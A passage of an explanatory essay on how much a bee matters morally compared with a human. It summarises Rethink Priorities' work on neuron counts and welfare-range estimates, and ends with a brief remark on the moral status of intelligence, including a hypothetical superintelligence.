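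Adam Shriver, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines three arguments for this rule. One is that animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals have more moral weight. Shriver doubts both links. We can imagine a mind becoming more intelligent without feeling anything more intensely, and few people would discount the pain of a child or someone with dementia because they scored low on an intelligence test. Intelligence might soften pain, since a person can remember that it will soon be over, but it can also make pain worse, since a person can lie awake dreading the next operation.

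Another argument is that more neurons produce more consciousness, or stronger feelings. In one study, people with a thicker cortex in a particular region were more sensitive to pain, but other studies have linked more pain to smaller brain regions. These mixed results are good evidence against a simple rule within our species, but weaker evidence about bees and humans, because human brains vary little in size compared with the difference in neuron count between a human and a bee, which is about 86,000 to one.

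The remaining argument is that each ability that matters morally requires a minimum number of neurons. Shriver accepts that there must be some minimum. To feel pain, for example, an animal probably needs some representation of its body and of how strong the pain is. But bees have several abilities that scientists once thought required large brains, so he would rather test for the abilities than guess from the neuron count. He concludes that neuron counts should contribute to an estimate of moral weight but shouldn't determine it alone.

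### How much can a bee feel?

Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate the *welfare range* of several species, which is the difference between the best and worst an animal can feel at any one time. The table gives the estimates, with the human range set at 1.

| Animal | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 |
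| Carp | 0.089 | 0–0.568 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0–0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0–0.073 |

The researchers searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits that might indicate how strongly an animal can feel, such as signs of emotion and complex decision-making. They assumed that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. They think dropping the first assumption might cut the animals' figures by about two-thirds, which would lower the bee's to 0.024.

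The figures also allow for the possibility that an animal feels nothing. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the project's technical document, gives bees a median probability of sentience of 0.42, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.91. Someone sure that bees are sentient should therefore use a figure higher than 0.071.

The estimate of 0.071 is for a single moment, and a summer bee lives for about six weeks. Even if we accept the estimate, a bee's capacity for welfare over its whole life would be only about a ten-thousandth of that of a person who lives to 80. It therefore doesn't follow that 14 bees matter as much as one person.

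Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders and finds it implausible that bees rank above salmon. It suspects that fish scored low largely because scientists have studied them less. The method lowers an animal's score when evidence is missing, so bees may rank higher partly because scientists have studied them more. The researchers also recorded only whether an animal has a trait, not how much of it. A bee and a person who can both reverse a learned choice get the same credit, which probably makes bees look closer to us than they are.

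If we average over the uncertainty, the answer can depend on the choice of unit. Suppose we are 90 per cent confident that a human matters 86,000 times as much as a bee, and 10 per cent confident that a bee matters 0.071 times as much as a human. If we set the human's weight at 1, the bee's average weight is about 0.0071, so the human matters 141 times as much. If we keep the same beliefs but set the bee's weight at 1, the human's average weight is about 77,400.

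### Why intelligence might still matter morally

Several of the traits behind the welfare estimates are cognitive, so even this method doesn't fully separate feeling from intelligence. We also have good reasons to think that a more complex mind has more at stake. A person who learns that she has a year to live can grieve for the whole year, and her death will cut short plans, friendships and work she cares about. A bee may feel pain when it dies, but as far as we know it has no hopes for the future. If welfare includes getting what we want over a lifetime, a mind that can want more things, and further ahead, can gain and lose more.

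This seems to me a strong reason to give a human death more weight than a bee's.

Having plans is a weaker reason to give more weight to a human's physical pain, since a burn may hurt just as much without them. Some philosophers go further and hold that equal amounts of welfare count for more in some beings than in others. Rethink Priorities considers that view very hard to defend.

If moral status kept rising with intelligence, a superintelligence could matter more than we do, perhaps by as much as we matter more than bees. Many people would resist this, just as they would deny that Einstein had a stronger right to life than his neighbours. One explanation for both judgments is that moral status depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to plan a life and care how it goes. Humans would pass it and bees probably wouldn't. A superintelligence that cared about its own future would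 have the same moral status as us, however much more intelligent it was. But if only feelings matter, a superintelligence that felt nothing would have less moral status than a bee that can suffer.
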